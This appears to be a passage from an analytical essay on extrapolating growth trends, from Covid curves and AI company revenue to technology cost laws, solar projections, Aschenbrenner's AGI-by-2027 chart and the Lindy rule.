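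The curves' common shape did not make early forecasts possible, because a forecaster needs a country's final toll to place it on the shared curve. Marsland and Mehta tested this on Italy, using only the data available 15, 13, 10 and 5 days before the peak in deaths. The fit gave virtually no information about the date of the peak or the final toll during the exponential phase, and the range was finite but still very wide during the power-law phase. They concluded that accurate prediction becomes possible only a few days before the peak, and they called their ranges a minimum because a change of policy could make the outcome vary more.

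The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington used the same S-shaped curve and tried to make up for the missing data with outside information. According to Marsland and Mehta, the institute assumed that the epidemic would run its course elsewhere about as fast as it had in Wuhan, a single city under an exceptionally strict lockdown. In mid-April 2020 the institute projected about 60,000 deaths in the United States by early August, but the country passed that number before the end of April.

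A curve that fit Italy's first wave of Covid-19 deaths well did not predict the second. Italy had about 35,000 deaths by the end of summer 2020, when the total had almost stopped rising, and roughly as many more by the end of the year. A curve with one ceiling cannot represent people going back to work and school. Epidemic forecasts also influence what they predict, because a government that believes a frightening forecast will act to prevent that outcome.

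### Two trillion dollars by 2030

The revenue of AI companies has a less obvious limit than the spread of a virus or the weight of a baby. Marcus called the forecast that Anthropic would have $2 trillion of revenue in 2030 a "perfect example" of the trillion pound baby fallacy. He was answering a post by Steve Hou, who had seen a clip in which the investor David Sacks predicted about $2 trillion by extending Anthropic's growth over the previous two years. The investment firm Coatue projected a similar figure for 2030, $1.995 trillion, but that was the value of the whole company, not a year's revenue (Newcomer, 2026, *Coatue Projected $1.995 Trillion Valuation for Anthropic in 2030*).

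AI companies usually quote a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. It is typically the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who collected Anthropic's announcements.

| Date | Anthropic's annual run rate |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | about $0.1 billion |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion |
| Early April 2026 | over $30 billion |
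| May 2026 | over $47 billion |
| End of July 2026 | $65 billion |

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cites a press report for the July figure. From the end of 2023 to July 2026, the run rate doubled more than nine times, or once every 3.3 months, which is almost as fast as the baby in the joke.

Growth then seems to have slowed. *AI泡沫破了吗？*, a Chinese report by 鲍 on a podcast by four American investors, gives Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year. That is hardly more than July's run rate, so either growth was weak in August and September or the run rate had overstated revenue.

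To grow from $67 billion to $2 trillion in 2030, revenue would have to double almost five times, or about once every nine and a half months. The forecast assumes that growth slows to about a third of its past pace of doubling every three months. At the past pace, revenue would reach $2 trillion around the end of 2027 and equal the output of the entire world in 2029. Marcus's label fits the method that Hou attributed to Sacks better than it fits the $2 trillion forecast. In another post, Marcus wrote that slower growth in coding tools "basically destroys" the $2 trillion extrapolations. But revenue could still meet the target if its growth slowed a great deal.

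The known limits do not rule out Anthropic reaching $2 trillion in revenue. Fortune's *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'* (2026) gives world output as $120 trillion a year, so $2 trillion would be about 1.7% of it. That percentage overstates Anthropic's share, because revenue includes money that a company passes on to its suppliers, and output figures leave out such double counting. Anthropic puts the market it could serve at $30 trillion. Revenue of $2 trillion would be unprecedented, but not impossible in the way that a ten-year-old weighing trillions of pounds is. The Enterprise AI Show's *After the Anthropic IPO* (2026) notes that the largest companies by revenue, Amazon and Walmart, take in just over $700 billion.

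Other companies are the natural comparison, and they suggest a much lower figure. The podcast's hosts discussed a model in which Anthropic would break even with revenue growth of 70% in 2027, tapering to 30% in 2030. If the rate falls in even steps, revenue grows about fivefold over those four years. From the third-quarter pace, that growth would bring revenue to about $330 billion, a sixth of the disputed forecast.

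But forecasts based on this reference class have recently been too low. You and Bye say that technology companies with more than $1 billion in revenue very rarely grow by over 100% a year. A forecaster who assumed that Anthropic's run rate would double every year from the end of 2024 would have predicted $2 billion for the end of 2025 and $4 billion for the end of 2026. In January 2026 Coatue, an investor with an incentive to be optimistic, expected the run rate to reach $30 billion by the end of the year, but Anthropic passed that level in early April.

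Looking at causes lets You and Bye explain both the surprising jump in AI revenue and the doubt about what comes next. They suggest that coding agents became good enough to be widely useful in late 2025, and that revenue jumped as customers adopted them. If that was a single step, growth should slow once most potential customers have the tools. If better models keep opening up new kinds of work, each step may start another S-curve. They also calculate that AI revenue, if it tripled every year, would match the present world economy in about six years. They conclude that by then either growth will have slowed or AI will have transformed the economy, and they don't offer the calculation as a forecast.

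OpenAI's revenue flattened while all of these limits were still far away. Its run rate at the end of November 2026 was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Revenue had grown by 50% from the second quarter to the third, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). Two more months of growth at that rate would have brought the run rate to about $65 billion.

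Forlini lists causes that no one could have seen in a revenue curve in September, including a poorly received model and strong competition from Anthropic and Google. Customers can switch to a rival, so one company's revenue can stall while the industry keeps growing. Two flat months are also too short a record to establish $50 billion as OpenAI's ceiling, since they provide about as little data as the baby's parent had. OpenAI says that its revenue run rate from businesses doubled in the third quarter and that advertising is growing rapidly.

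### Chips, power, data and money

Forecasts that AI progress will soon stop often cite a shortage of some input. Axios' *AI industry's exponential faith throws a curve* accepts that every real exponential eventually flattens and says the open question is how many doublings come first. It suggests that power, water or money could run short, or the public could lose faith in AI. Marcus also mentions energy and chips.

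Researchers can estimate some of these limits by counting power plants and chip factories, without looking at AI's performance. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that developers could probably carry out a training run of about 2 × 10^29 operations by 2030, roughly 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. It expected power and chips to be the tightest constraints. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 10,000-fold increase from GPT-4 takes between six and seven years, so the estimate implied that the growth could continue until the end of the decade.

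The money available also sets a rough limit on growth in computing power. If a developer spends $50 billion a year on computing and doubles the amount every year, it will be spending 1% of world output in less than five years, and two such developers will be spending 2%. Spending cannot keep doubling for long after that, so growth in computing power would then depend mainly on chips becoming cheaper and more efficient.

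Shortages are already slowing some purchases. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told the investor Ben Horowitz that supplies of AI chips would not return to normal before the end of 2028. Another investor, Chamath Palihapitiya, said on a podcast that he expects power to be the next bottleneck. He also warned that many data centres depend on loans with variable interest rates, so a rise in rates could hold back construction even if AI were doing well. These are the opinions of people with large stakes in the industry. Sellers would also expect a shortage when demand is growing faster than factories can expand.

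A chip shortage slows the growth of computing power, but the total still rises because factories keep producing chips. Developers can also get more out of the chips they have. If the gains from better data and better designs in Patel and Han's experiments multiply, their combined effect was equivalent to increasing computing power about 1.9 times each year, with no extra chips for the final training run. A real shortage would probably reduce these gains, because researchers need chips to test new ideas.

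The supply of human-written text is limited, and developers can use up the best of it. They have partly got around this with reinforcement learning, which also kept OpenAI's models improving while its pretraining stalled. Even a correct forecast of that stall would not have shown when progress would end.

Progress can also slow while every input is still plentiful. Marcus suggests that AI has advanced fastest in programming and mathematics because software can check the answers, and that the same methods may work less well in fields where it can't. More chips would not remove that obstacle, and estimates of the world's chip or power supply cannot show when developers will encounter it.

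## How extrapolated technology trends have turned out

Some technologies run into obstacles that nobody could have estimated in advance, while others improve for decades without meeting any. Forecasters can estimate how often trends continue by comparing what extrapolation would have predicted for past trends with what happened. Researchers have done this for dozens of technologies at once, which is better evidence than a handful of famous successes and failures.

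### Rival laws and 62 technologies

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas for how unit costs fall. It used yearly cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, aluminium and beer, with records covering 10 to 39 years.

Moore's law, in its general form, is an exponential decline over time:

y = B·e^(−m·t).

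Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft production, makes cost a power law of x, the total number of units produced so far:

y = B·x^(−w).

If w is 0.32, each doubling of total production cuts the cost by 20%. The other formulas used annual production, a one-year delay, or a combination of two variables.

The team tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting from every possible past year using only the data up to then, and checking the forecasts against later data. This produced 37,745 forecast errors. Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, closely followed by Moore's law. A formula that combined time with total production fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the team dropped it from the final comparison.

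For the remaining five formulas, a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty. With errors measured in powers of ten, the square root of the error started at about 0.17 and rose by about 0.025 for each year of forecast distance.

Wright's and Moore's laws did almost equally well because production also tends to grow exponentially. If total production is x = A·e^(g·t), Wright's law becomes Moore's law, with cost falling exponentially over time at rate m = w·g. Measured values of w were close to m/g for nearly all the technologies, so the two laws were hard to tell apart from the data.

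Wright's law also needs a production forecast to predict the cost in a particular year. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) gave it the true production figures in advance, and it still performed much like Moore's law across 51 products. They see its main advantage in policy questions. If making more units causes costs to fall, Wright's law, unlike Moore's law, can be used to estimate the effect of a subsidy.

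### Costs as a random walk with drift

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line to all the past data and forecast from the line, even when the latest cost was well off it. Solar electricity had recently become more expensive than its trend, so their forecast for it began with a sharp drop in the first year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started from the latest cost instead. Their model is a random walk with drift, another name for the simple stochastic trend described earlier:

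y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t,

where y is now the natural logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift), and n is a random shock with standard deviation K.

To forecast τ years ahead, they add τ times the average past change to the latest value. The average of m yearly changes is just the last value minus the first, divided by m, so it depends only on the two ends of the record. The average squared error follows the formula given earlier for stochastic trends, which in Farmer and Lafond's notation is

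K²·(τ + τ²/m),

where m counts yearly changes, so m = 3 requires four yearly costs. For a ten-year forecast it gives the following, using the K of 0.15 that Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar modules.

| Ten-year forecast | m = 3 | m = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| New shocks, τ | 10 | 10 |
| Error in the drift, τ²/m | 33.3 | 5 |
| Sum | 43.3 | 15 |
| Typical error if K is 0.15 | Factor of 2.7 | Factor of 1.8 |
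| 95% range if the data give an estimate of 0.15 for K | Factor of 70 either way | Factor of 3.4 either way |

When a forecast is based on three past changes, most of its error comes from misjudging the drift, but with twenty, most comes from future shocks, which a longer record cannot remove.

The last row is so much wider for the short record because the forecaster has to estimate K from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond's full formula expresses the squared error in units of the estimated K² and multiplies the sum by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 1.12 for m = 20. The formula applies only when m is greater than 3. For m = 3 the average squared error in these units is infinite, because three changes can be nearly identical by chance, so the estimate of K can be close to zero.

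Farmer and Lafond tested the model by making 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, each based on only six years of costs and reaching up to 20 years ahead. Errors grew with forecast distance much as the formula predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Farmer and Lafond accounted for the difference by assuming that 63% of each year's shock recurs the next year. They chose 63% because it matched the errors, while estimates from the individual technologies averaged about 25%. The test therefore supports the model's prediction of how errors grow with distance more strongly than its prediction of their absolute size.

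Forecasts from longer records were more accurate, up to the longest records examined in detail, which had 16 yearly changes. If trends had often changed direction, the older data would have made the forecasts worse. For forecasts more than about eleven years ahead, there was some evidence that costs fell slightly less than predicted, though few technologies had records long enough to check.

Faster trends were also less steady. The cost of milk in the United States fell by about 2% a year, with a K of 0.02. The cost of DNA sequencing more than halved each year on average (μ = −0.84), with a K of 0.83. With six years of data, the simple formula puts the typical error of a ten-year forecast at 12% for milk and a factor of more than 90 for sequencing. The fastest trends, which people are most tempted to extend, have the largest errors.

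The test was also easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the full record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen. A forecaster in the early years of nuclear power could not have known to leave it out, and expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for decades. The results therefore apply to technologies that did improve, and a forecaster does not yet know whether a new technology will be one of them.

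### Newer tests against experts and S-curves

Trend formulas have also done better than expert opinion. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked both against the actual costs of six energy technologies in 2019. The forecasts from Wright's and Moore's laws were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges included those costs more often. But both experts and formulas underestimated progress in almost every technology. The team thinks this is probably because policies and markets had changed the whole energy sector, which would push many forecasts wrong in the same direction.

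Trend formulas need past data, which new technologies don't have. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes how Sievert and colleagues (2024) worked around this. They asked experts how complex and customised a technology's parts were, instead of what it would cost, and then took the rate of improvement from past technologies of similar design. For solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs.

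The largest recent test is of how widely people use a technology. Such use has a ceiling, so the test bears directly on S-curves. In *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis, Wagenvoort (2026) found that standard fits tend to put the ceiling too low, and that this bias can persist even when 30% of the curve is visible. A new method in the thesis starts from growth patterns across 120 past technologies and adjusts them to the case at hand. Once a technology had reached 5% of its final level, the method's forecasts were typically within a factor of two of the outcome, in some cases many decades ahead.

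That is much better than early data from a single technology would allow, because most of the information about the ceiling comes from the reference class. But the class is itself biased, since all 120 technologies had reached at least 80% of their estimated ceiling, and Wagenvoort acknowledges that the collection favours successful ones.

### Solar power: too low and too high

The International Energy Agency's solar projections are the standard example of predicting a slowdown too early. In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar capacity, and the agency projected 244 gigawatts for 2030, a level the world passed in 2016. The right-hand column below shows what capacity would have been if it had grown at a steady rate towards the agency's figure.

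| Year | Actual capacity (gigawatts) | Steady growth to 244 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 23 | 23 |
| 2012 | about 100 | 32 |
| 2016 | about 300 | 51 |
| 2020 | about 750 | 79 |
| 2024 | 2,200 | 124 |

The agency repeatedly raised its projections, but for years each new one showed annual additions levelling off near their latest value. Astral Codex Ten ranks these projections second in a "hall of fame" of slowdowns that forecasters predicted too early.

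The agency defends its scenarios by saying that they are not forecasts. Its main scenario works out where the policies that governments have adopted or announced would lead, and governments later adopted stronger ones. This defence is fair for any single scenario but less convincing for a long series of misses in the same direction, which suggests that the assumptions about solar power itself were too pessimistic. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most models of energy and the economy have overestimated the cost of renewable power and underestimated how fast it would spread. Despite the criticism, many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic, according to *Clean technology cost projections*.

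Part of the reason may be social. A researcher named Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar power has fallen that fast. Gambhir also warned that prices could stop falling, and they rose in early 2021 when polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, became expensive.

Extending the exponential would also have given a wrong forecast, but one that was too high. Capacity doubled about every 1.9 years between 2009 and 2016. At that rate, it would have reached about 5,600 gigawatts in 2024, about 2.6 times the true figure. That is still far closer than the agency's 2009 projection.

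Farmer and Lafond's paper contains a similar pair of forecasts. Simply extending the trend suggested that solar energy could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while in a high-renewables scenario from the agency, solar panels generated 16% of electricity in 2050. By Wagenvoort's figures, solar power supplied about 6% of electricity in 2024 and between 2% and 3% of all useful energy. To supply 20% of energy by 2027, solar power would have to grow about eightfold in three years, but it has been growing by roughly 30% a year. If that growth lasts, solar power will pass 16% of electricity before 2030, about two decades earlier than in the scenario.

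Wagenvoort's forecast for solar output in 2050 has a median of about 80 petawatt-hours a year, with a 90% range of 13 to 470. The median is as much as all the useful energy the world consumes today. The 1,837 scenarios collected for the UN climate panel's latest full assessment have a median of 7.7. Wind power's growth, however, seems to have begun to slow, and many of the same scenarios are higher than Wagenvoort's forecast for wind. Assuming from the solar record that official scenarios are always too low would therefore produce wrong forecasts for wind power.

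### Birth rates and oil wells

Forecasters can also predict that a decline will end sooner than it does. As Astral Codex Ten describes, the United Nations has repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would soon level off in countries where they then kept falling. In South Korea, the rate fell from about 1.2 children per woman in 2015 to 0.72 in 2023, then rose slightly.

The UN expected a levelling-off because its method draws on other countries with low birth rates, and in several of them the rate had partly recovered. South Korea turned out to be a poor match for those countries. Forecasts for the world can still be good when forecasts for single countries are wrong, because many of the errors cancel out. In 1958 the UN projected about 6.3 billion people for the year 2000, and the true figure was about 6.1 billion.

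Early predictions of a ceiling are harder to dismiss for oil, because the amount in the ground is limited. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that US oil production would peak around 1970 and world production between 1985 and 2000. The reasoning uses a logistic curve for the total amount extracted over time, which means yearly production peaks at the inflection point, when half the oil is gone.

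Oil production in the United States did peak in 1970 and declined for most of the next four decades. World production did not peak when predicted, and it is now more than a quarter higher than in 2000. *Sigmoids behaving badly* collects the many later predictions that world production was about to peak. These failed one after another, even though the forecasters had plenty of data and a sound reason to expect a limit.

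The ceiling of Hubbert's curve is the amount of oil that companies can extract at a price people will pay, which is less than the amount in the ground. Horizontal drilling and hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure fluid, raised that ceiling. In 2018 they pushed US oil production above its 1970 peak, so even Hubbert's successful forecast held only until new techniques arrived.

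### Airspeed and clock speeds

The airspeed record grew for decades and then stopped. The figures below are official records for crewed aircraft.

| Year | Record (km/h) | Engine |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 204 | Piston engine and propeller |
| 1939 | 755 | Piston engine and propeller |
| 1945 | 976 | Jet |
| 1956 | 1,822 | Jet |
| 1965 | 3,332 | Jet, working partly as a ramjet at top speed |
| 1976 | 3,530 | Jet, working partly as a ramjet at top speed |

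From 1939 to 1965, the aircraft speed record doubled about every 12 years. An analyst who extended that trend from 1965 would have expected aircraft to reach orbital speed shortly after 2000 and nearly 110,000 km/h by 2026, but the record set in 1976 still stands.

Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, so the trend in aircraft speed could continue past the 1940s only because engineers had developed jets. At around 3,500 km/h, heating and fuel use made further gains very expensive. Faster flight was still physically possible, and in 1967 the X-15, a rocket plane that a bomber carried aloft, flew at more than 7,000 km/h. But airlines and air forces had little use for such speeds, and Astral Codex Ten suggests that a good economist could have predicted that nobody would pay for the next increase.

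Rapid growth in processor clock speeds, which set how many steps a chip performs each second, stopped even more abruptly. Intel's fastest chips went from 66 megahertz in 1993 to 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, doubling about every 1.9 years. Twenty more years at that pace would have brought them to about 6,000 gigahertz. Intel's fastest desktop chip in 2024 ran at up to 6.2 gigahertz, so the extrapolation was almost a thousand times too high.

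Clock speeds stalled because of heat. For decades, engineers could lower a chip's voltage each time they shrank its transistors, which let them raise the clock speed without making the chip hotter. By about 2004, the transistors leaked too much current for the voltage to keep falling. Chip engineers understood this problem before it appeared in the clock-speed data.

The number of transistors on a chip kept growing, however, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip. A forecast made in 2004 by extending past growth would have been accurate for transistor counts but badly wrong for clock speeds, although the two graphs looked equally impressive at the time.

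### One exponential made of many S-curves

The airspeed record shows how a long exponential can consist of several S-curves. Each technique improves quickly and approaches its limit, then another with a higher limit replaces it. On a logarithmic graph, the successive S-curves can form a nearly straight line.

Suppose a measure of performance is the sum of a series of logistic curves, each with a growth rate of 0.6 a year. Their ceilings are 1, 10, 100 and so on, and each curve reaches half its ceiling ten years after the one before. After an initial period, the total grows tenfold per decade and stays within about 24% of a steady exponential.

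Now suppose that the fifth technique, with a ceiling of 10,000, turns out to be the last.

| Year | Total if new techniques keep arriving | Total if the fifth is the last |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,360 | 6,110 |
| 45 | 15,500 | 10,600 |
| 50 | 63,600 | 11,100 |
| 60 | 636,000 | 11,100 |

The two totals differ by 4% in year 40, which a forecaster could easily mistake for noise, but by a factor of 57 in year 60. The record up to year 40 includes four successful switches from one technique to the next, but it provides almost no information about whether there will be a fifth.

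A forecaster who extends such a trend is therefore assuming that new techniques will arrive on time. If each has an 80% chance of doing so, the chance that the next three all do is 51%. Estimating these chances requires knowing which techniques laboratories are developing, how far they are from working, and whether anyone will pay for them. Forecasts of a plateau depend on the same facts, because an S-curve fitted to the current technique describes the whole trend only if no new technique replaces the current one.

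### Graded predictions and famous trends

Published predictions about technology have a poor record. Funk (2017), in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*, graded the 40 "breakthrough technologies" that *MIT Technology Review* chose between 2001 and 2005. Seven were too vague to assess. Of the other 33, only four had markets of more than $10 billion about a decade later, and 14 had markets of less than $100 million. The magazine also missed eight technologies whose markets passed $10 billion, including smartphones and cloud computing.

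Market size is a crude test, since a useful medical technique can have a small market. Funk's explanation is that the editors relied on conversations with scientists about promising research. Funk recommends instead following how fast a technology's cost and performance are improving.

An older set of forecasts gives that advice some support. In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 likely innovations, and a later review judged more than 40% of the forecasts successful. Forecasts about computers and communications, the fields with the steadiest trends, did best, at about 80%.

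Futurists have predicted badly when they extended a trend to fields that don't share its causes. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known forecaster of this kind, reasons from exponential progress in computing to rapid progress in almost every field. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within a decade it would rise by more than a year every year. US life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years per year, and the rise did not speed up. Estimates of Kurzweil's overall accuracy run from 86%, in a count favourable to him, to 7%, partly because many of his predictions are open to interpretation.

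The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar weakness when he graded thousands of forecasts about politics and economics. Experts who applied one big idea to every question did worse than those who drew on many kinds of evidence and revised their views.

Famous cases, including solar power and airspeed, are a biased sample. People remember trends that lasted unusually long and forecasts that failed badly, but not a chemical whose price fell by 6% a year as expected. Counting famous cases therefore cannot show which error is more common. These cases also give a false idea of how fast technologies usually improve. Only six of Farmer and Lafond's 53 improving technologies became cheaper by more than about 10% a year, and four of those six were electronic hardware.

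## What the baby argument proves, and how long to expect an unexplained trend to last

The trillion pound baby is another famous case, and one case cannot show how often fast growth ends early. People who bring it up are usually making a different point, which is that a forecaster's reasoning would lead a parent to an absurd result. In steps, the argument runs:

1. The forecast rests on early growth.
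2. A baby's early growth is just as fast.
3. The baby's growth does not continue.
4. So the forecast fails.

The baby argument refutes the rule that what has doubled will go on doubling. The rule covers everything that grows, so a single baby is enough to disprove it. A forecaster who relied only on this rule has no reason left to expect more growth, though the forecast may still come true. Anyone who expected solar power to keep doubling after 2009 merely because it had doubled before was using the same rule, and still came closer than the International Energy Agency.

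Most forecasters have some further reason for expecting growth to continue. The baby example doesn't address that reason, so step 4 does not follow. The same steps would prove the opposite if we replaced the baby with solar power, which grew fast early and kept growing. Whether a forecast is more like the baby or solar power depends on what it has in common with each besides fast early growth.

### What to compare

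The simplest comparison is between the number of doublings a forecaster has observed and the number the forecast still requires. The parent has observed one doubling, and the forecast requires 39 more. A forecast that requires about as many further doublings as the forecaster has already observed can still be wrong, but the baby argument doesn't apply to it.

A forecast should also depend on whether the forecaster has a reference class, knows what causes the growth, and knows of a ceiling. People have all three for babies, and all three are evidence against the parent's forecast.

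A forecast can be sound without doing well on every criterion. The COVID-19 warnings of early 2020 relied on very short records, but epidemiologists knew why cases were multiplying and only needed to predict a few weeks ahead.

### Marcus and the chart of AGI by 2027

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant AI that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He wrote in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, that accepting this argument "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

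One axis of his chart shows effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. The other translates that into human terms, with GPT-2, from 2019, as a preschooler, GPT-3 as an elementary schooler and GPT-4 as a smart high schooler. The line then continues for another jump of the same size.

Marcus (2024) replied the next day in *AGI by 2027?*, and most of his objections concern what the chart measures. He argued that GPT-4 did some things better than a smart high schooler and some worse, but did few of them reliably, and he would not have hired it for most teenagers' jobs even if it had a robot body. He called the relation between the two axes arbitrary and the data points imaginary. These objections would apply even if effective compute grew exactly as Aschenbrenner expected, because a correct forecast of compute does not show what a model trained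 with it can do.

Marcus also argued that progress had already fallen behind the curve. GPT-4 existed by August 2022, and no model of June 2024 beat it by as much as it had beaten the best models of 2020, on any measure he could think of. This is an informal hold-out test, but it covered only 22 months and Marcus gave no figures. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the data points are imaginary, because progress can only fall behind a curve that measures something.

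The baby argument is only one of the objections. Marcus wrote that the graph was drawn as if progress will simply continue, and called this "truly trillion pound baby stuff". In the same sentence he listed what the graph leaves out: unsolved problems with false statements, planning and reasoning; the possibility that text written by AI models is less useful for training than human text; and limits on energy and computing power. The list is more useful than the baby comparison because other people can investigate whether each item will slow progress.

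### Aschenbrenner's reasons

Aschenbrenner broke effective compute into parts and gave a reason to expect each part to grow, rather than relying on early growth alone. The computing power behind leading models had grown about tenfold every two years for a decade and a half, mostly because companies were spending more and buying specialised chips. They were already ordering much larger data centres. Since 2012, better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result at about the same rate. Together the two trends multiply effective compute by ten each year, or by about 60,000 between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2027. His best guess was 100,000.

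| | The baby | Aschenbrenner's chart |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings observed | 1 | 15 to 20 |
| Doublings projected | 39 | 10 to 20 |
| Reference class | Other children, who all stopped growing | Other technologies, few of which improved as fast |
| Known cause of growth | Hormones, which later end it | Spending, better chips and better algorithms |
| Known ceiling | About 100 lb for most boys of ten | Money and text, with a slowdown expected after the early 2030s |

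Aschenbrenner's forecast for compute has little in common with the joke, and it even includes a ceiling. He expected the largest data centres to cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion by 2030, and did not think companies could spend much more than that, so he predicted "a slow slog" after the early 2030s. He also warned that developers were running out of internet text. He saw a real chance that this would stall progress, but thought they would probably find a way around it. Marcus's complaint about ignored limits therefore applies more to the graph than to the chapter the graph comes from.

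The weaker part of the forecast is the step from compute to ability. Nobody can count the doublings between a preschooler and a high schooler, and the chart bases the relation on only three models. Aschenbrenner supported this step with test results. On MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, the best models went from about 5% to 50% in roughly a year and later passed 90%, although its creators had expected such progress to require new algorithms. He gave several more examples of sceptics who were wrong. Like a list of famous trends, his list is a biased sample, because it leaves out the sceptics who were right.

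Aschenbrenner also compared AI to a child who develops at three times the usual speed and has just finished high school. Taken literally, the comparison supports Marcus's argument. Four more years at triple speed would bring the child to about thirty, and people gain far less ability between 17 and 30 than between 4 and 17.

The deadline is still a year away, but parts of the forecast can already be checked. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) found that most of Aschenbrenner's predictions about technology and infrastructure were on track by May 2026, while most of those about politics were not. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the best score Aschenbrenner cited was about 60%, and he expected models to master the test within one or two model generations. By May 2026 a Google model had scored 94.3%.

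Raw computing power seems to have grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected, at least at one leading company. On his trend, a training run would have used at least 2.5 × 10^26 operations by the spring of 2026, but most of the Claude models released that year used less than 10^26, according to an Anthropic co-founder. Models improved anyway, largely because developers used reinforcement learning to teach them to reason at length before answering. Aschenbrenner had also predicted such gains, which he called "unhobbling", but he left them off the chart. So his forecast has done well so far, but only partly because of the trend he charted.

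### Piper on drawing and mocking trend lines

That outcome fits the advice Piper gave in Vox the same summer, which was to study the causes of growth instead of drawing or mocking trend lines. To predict the growth of solar power, analysts had to study how factories make the panels and why costs were falling. To predict COVID-19, they had to estimate how contagious the virus was and whether governments could contain it.

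Piper also doubted that existing tests measured general reasoning well enough to draw a trend line. This supports Marcus's objections to the chart, but it weakens his claim that progress had slowed, since detecting a slowdown also requires a good measure. METR's time horizon, first published the following year, was an attempt to provide one.

Piper's advice is sound, but detailed study takes time and may not explain the trend. People still have to decide what to expect in the meantime.

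### The Lindy rule

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, offered an answer in May 2026. He agrees that understanding a process is the best way to predict it, since we can know that all growth ends without knowing when. For a trend we don't understand at all, he recommends the Lindy rule, the default assumption that something will last about as long again as it already has. The name comes from a New York delicatessen where comedians speculated about how long shows would run.

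If a trend has lasted for a time t, the rule gives the chance that it will last at least s longer as

P(lasts s longer | has lasted t) = t / (t + s).

Alexander's example is a geyser with a sign that shows the time since its last eruption. If the sign reads 100,000 years, the formula gives a chance of about one in 900 million that the geyser will erupt within the next hour. If it reads ten minutes, the chance is 60/70, or 86%.

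He then applies the rule to AI. Counting from 2019, the trend was seven years old in 2026. The rule gives it a 7/9, or 78%, chance of lasting another two years, which leaves the 22% chance he cites that it ends within that time. He counts any change in the trend's shape as an end, including speeding up, so the chance of a slowdown under the rule is lower than 22%.

| Chance of lasting at least this much longer | A trend three months old | A trend seven years old |
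|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 days | 9 months |
| 78% | 26 days | 2 years |
| 50% | 3 months | 7 years |
| 10% | 2¼ years | 63 years |
| 2.5% | 9¾ years | 273 years |

Alexander writes that we should expect the AI trend to last "on average, another seven years". Seven years is the median, so the trend has an even chance of lasting longer than that. The mean is infinite. If every trend had to end within some maximum time M from now, the mean remaining time would be t·ln(1 + M/t), which for the AI trend is 35 years if M is a thousand years and 83 years if M is a million. The mean keeps rising as M increases, because the small chance that the trend lasts an extremely long time never becomes negligible.

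The 22% chance that the trend ends within two years also depends on whether seven more years is the median or the mean. Squaring t/(t + s) gives a formula that does have a mean of seven more years, but its median is only 2.9 years, and the chance that the trend ends within two years rises to 40%.

The last row of the table shows that the three-month-old boy must keep doubling for another 117 months to weigh 7.7 trillion lb at ten, and the chance of that is 3/(3 + 117), or 2.5%. So even a person who had never seen a child, and knew only that this one had doubled in weight, would consider the parent's forecast very unlikely. The parent could extend the trend by only ten days and still be 90% sure it would last.

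The rule still predicts far too much growth. Its median forecast is that the boy's weight will double again over the next three months, to 28 lb at six months, when a typical boy weighs about 17 lb. A 2.5% chance of 7.7 trillion lb is enough to raise his average forecast weight above 190 billion lb, so a forecaster who uses the rule should report the median.

### Gott at the Berlin Wall

The reasoning behind the formula comes from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997) describes his visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Gott had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he reasoned that his visit was equally likely to fall at any point in the wall's life, so there was a 50% chance that it fell in the middle half. If it fell at the start of the middle half, the wall's remaining life would be three times its current age, and if it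 fell at the end, a third of its current age. Gott told a friend that the wall had an even chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

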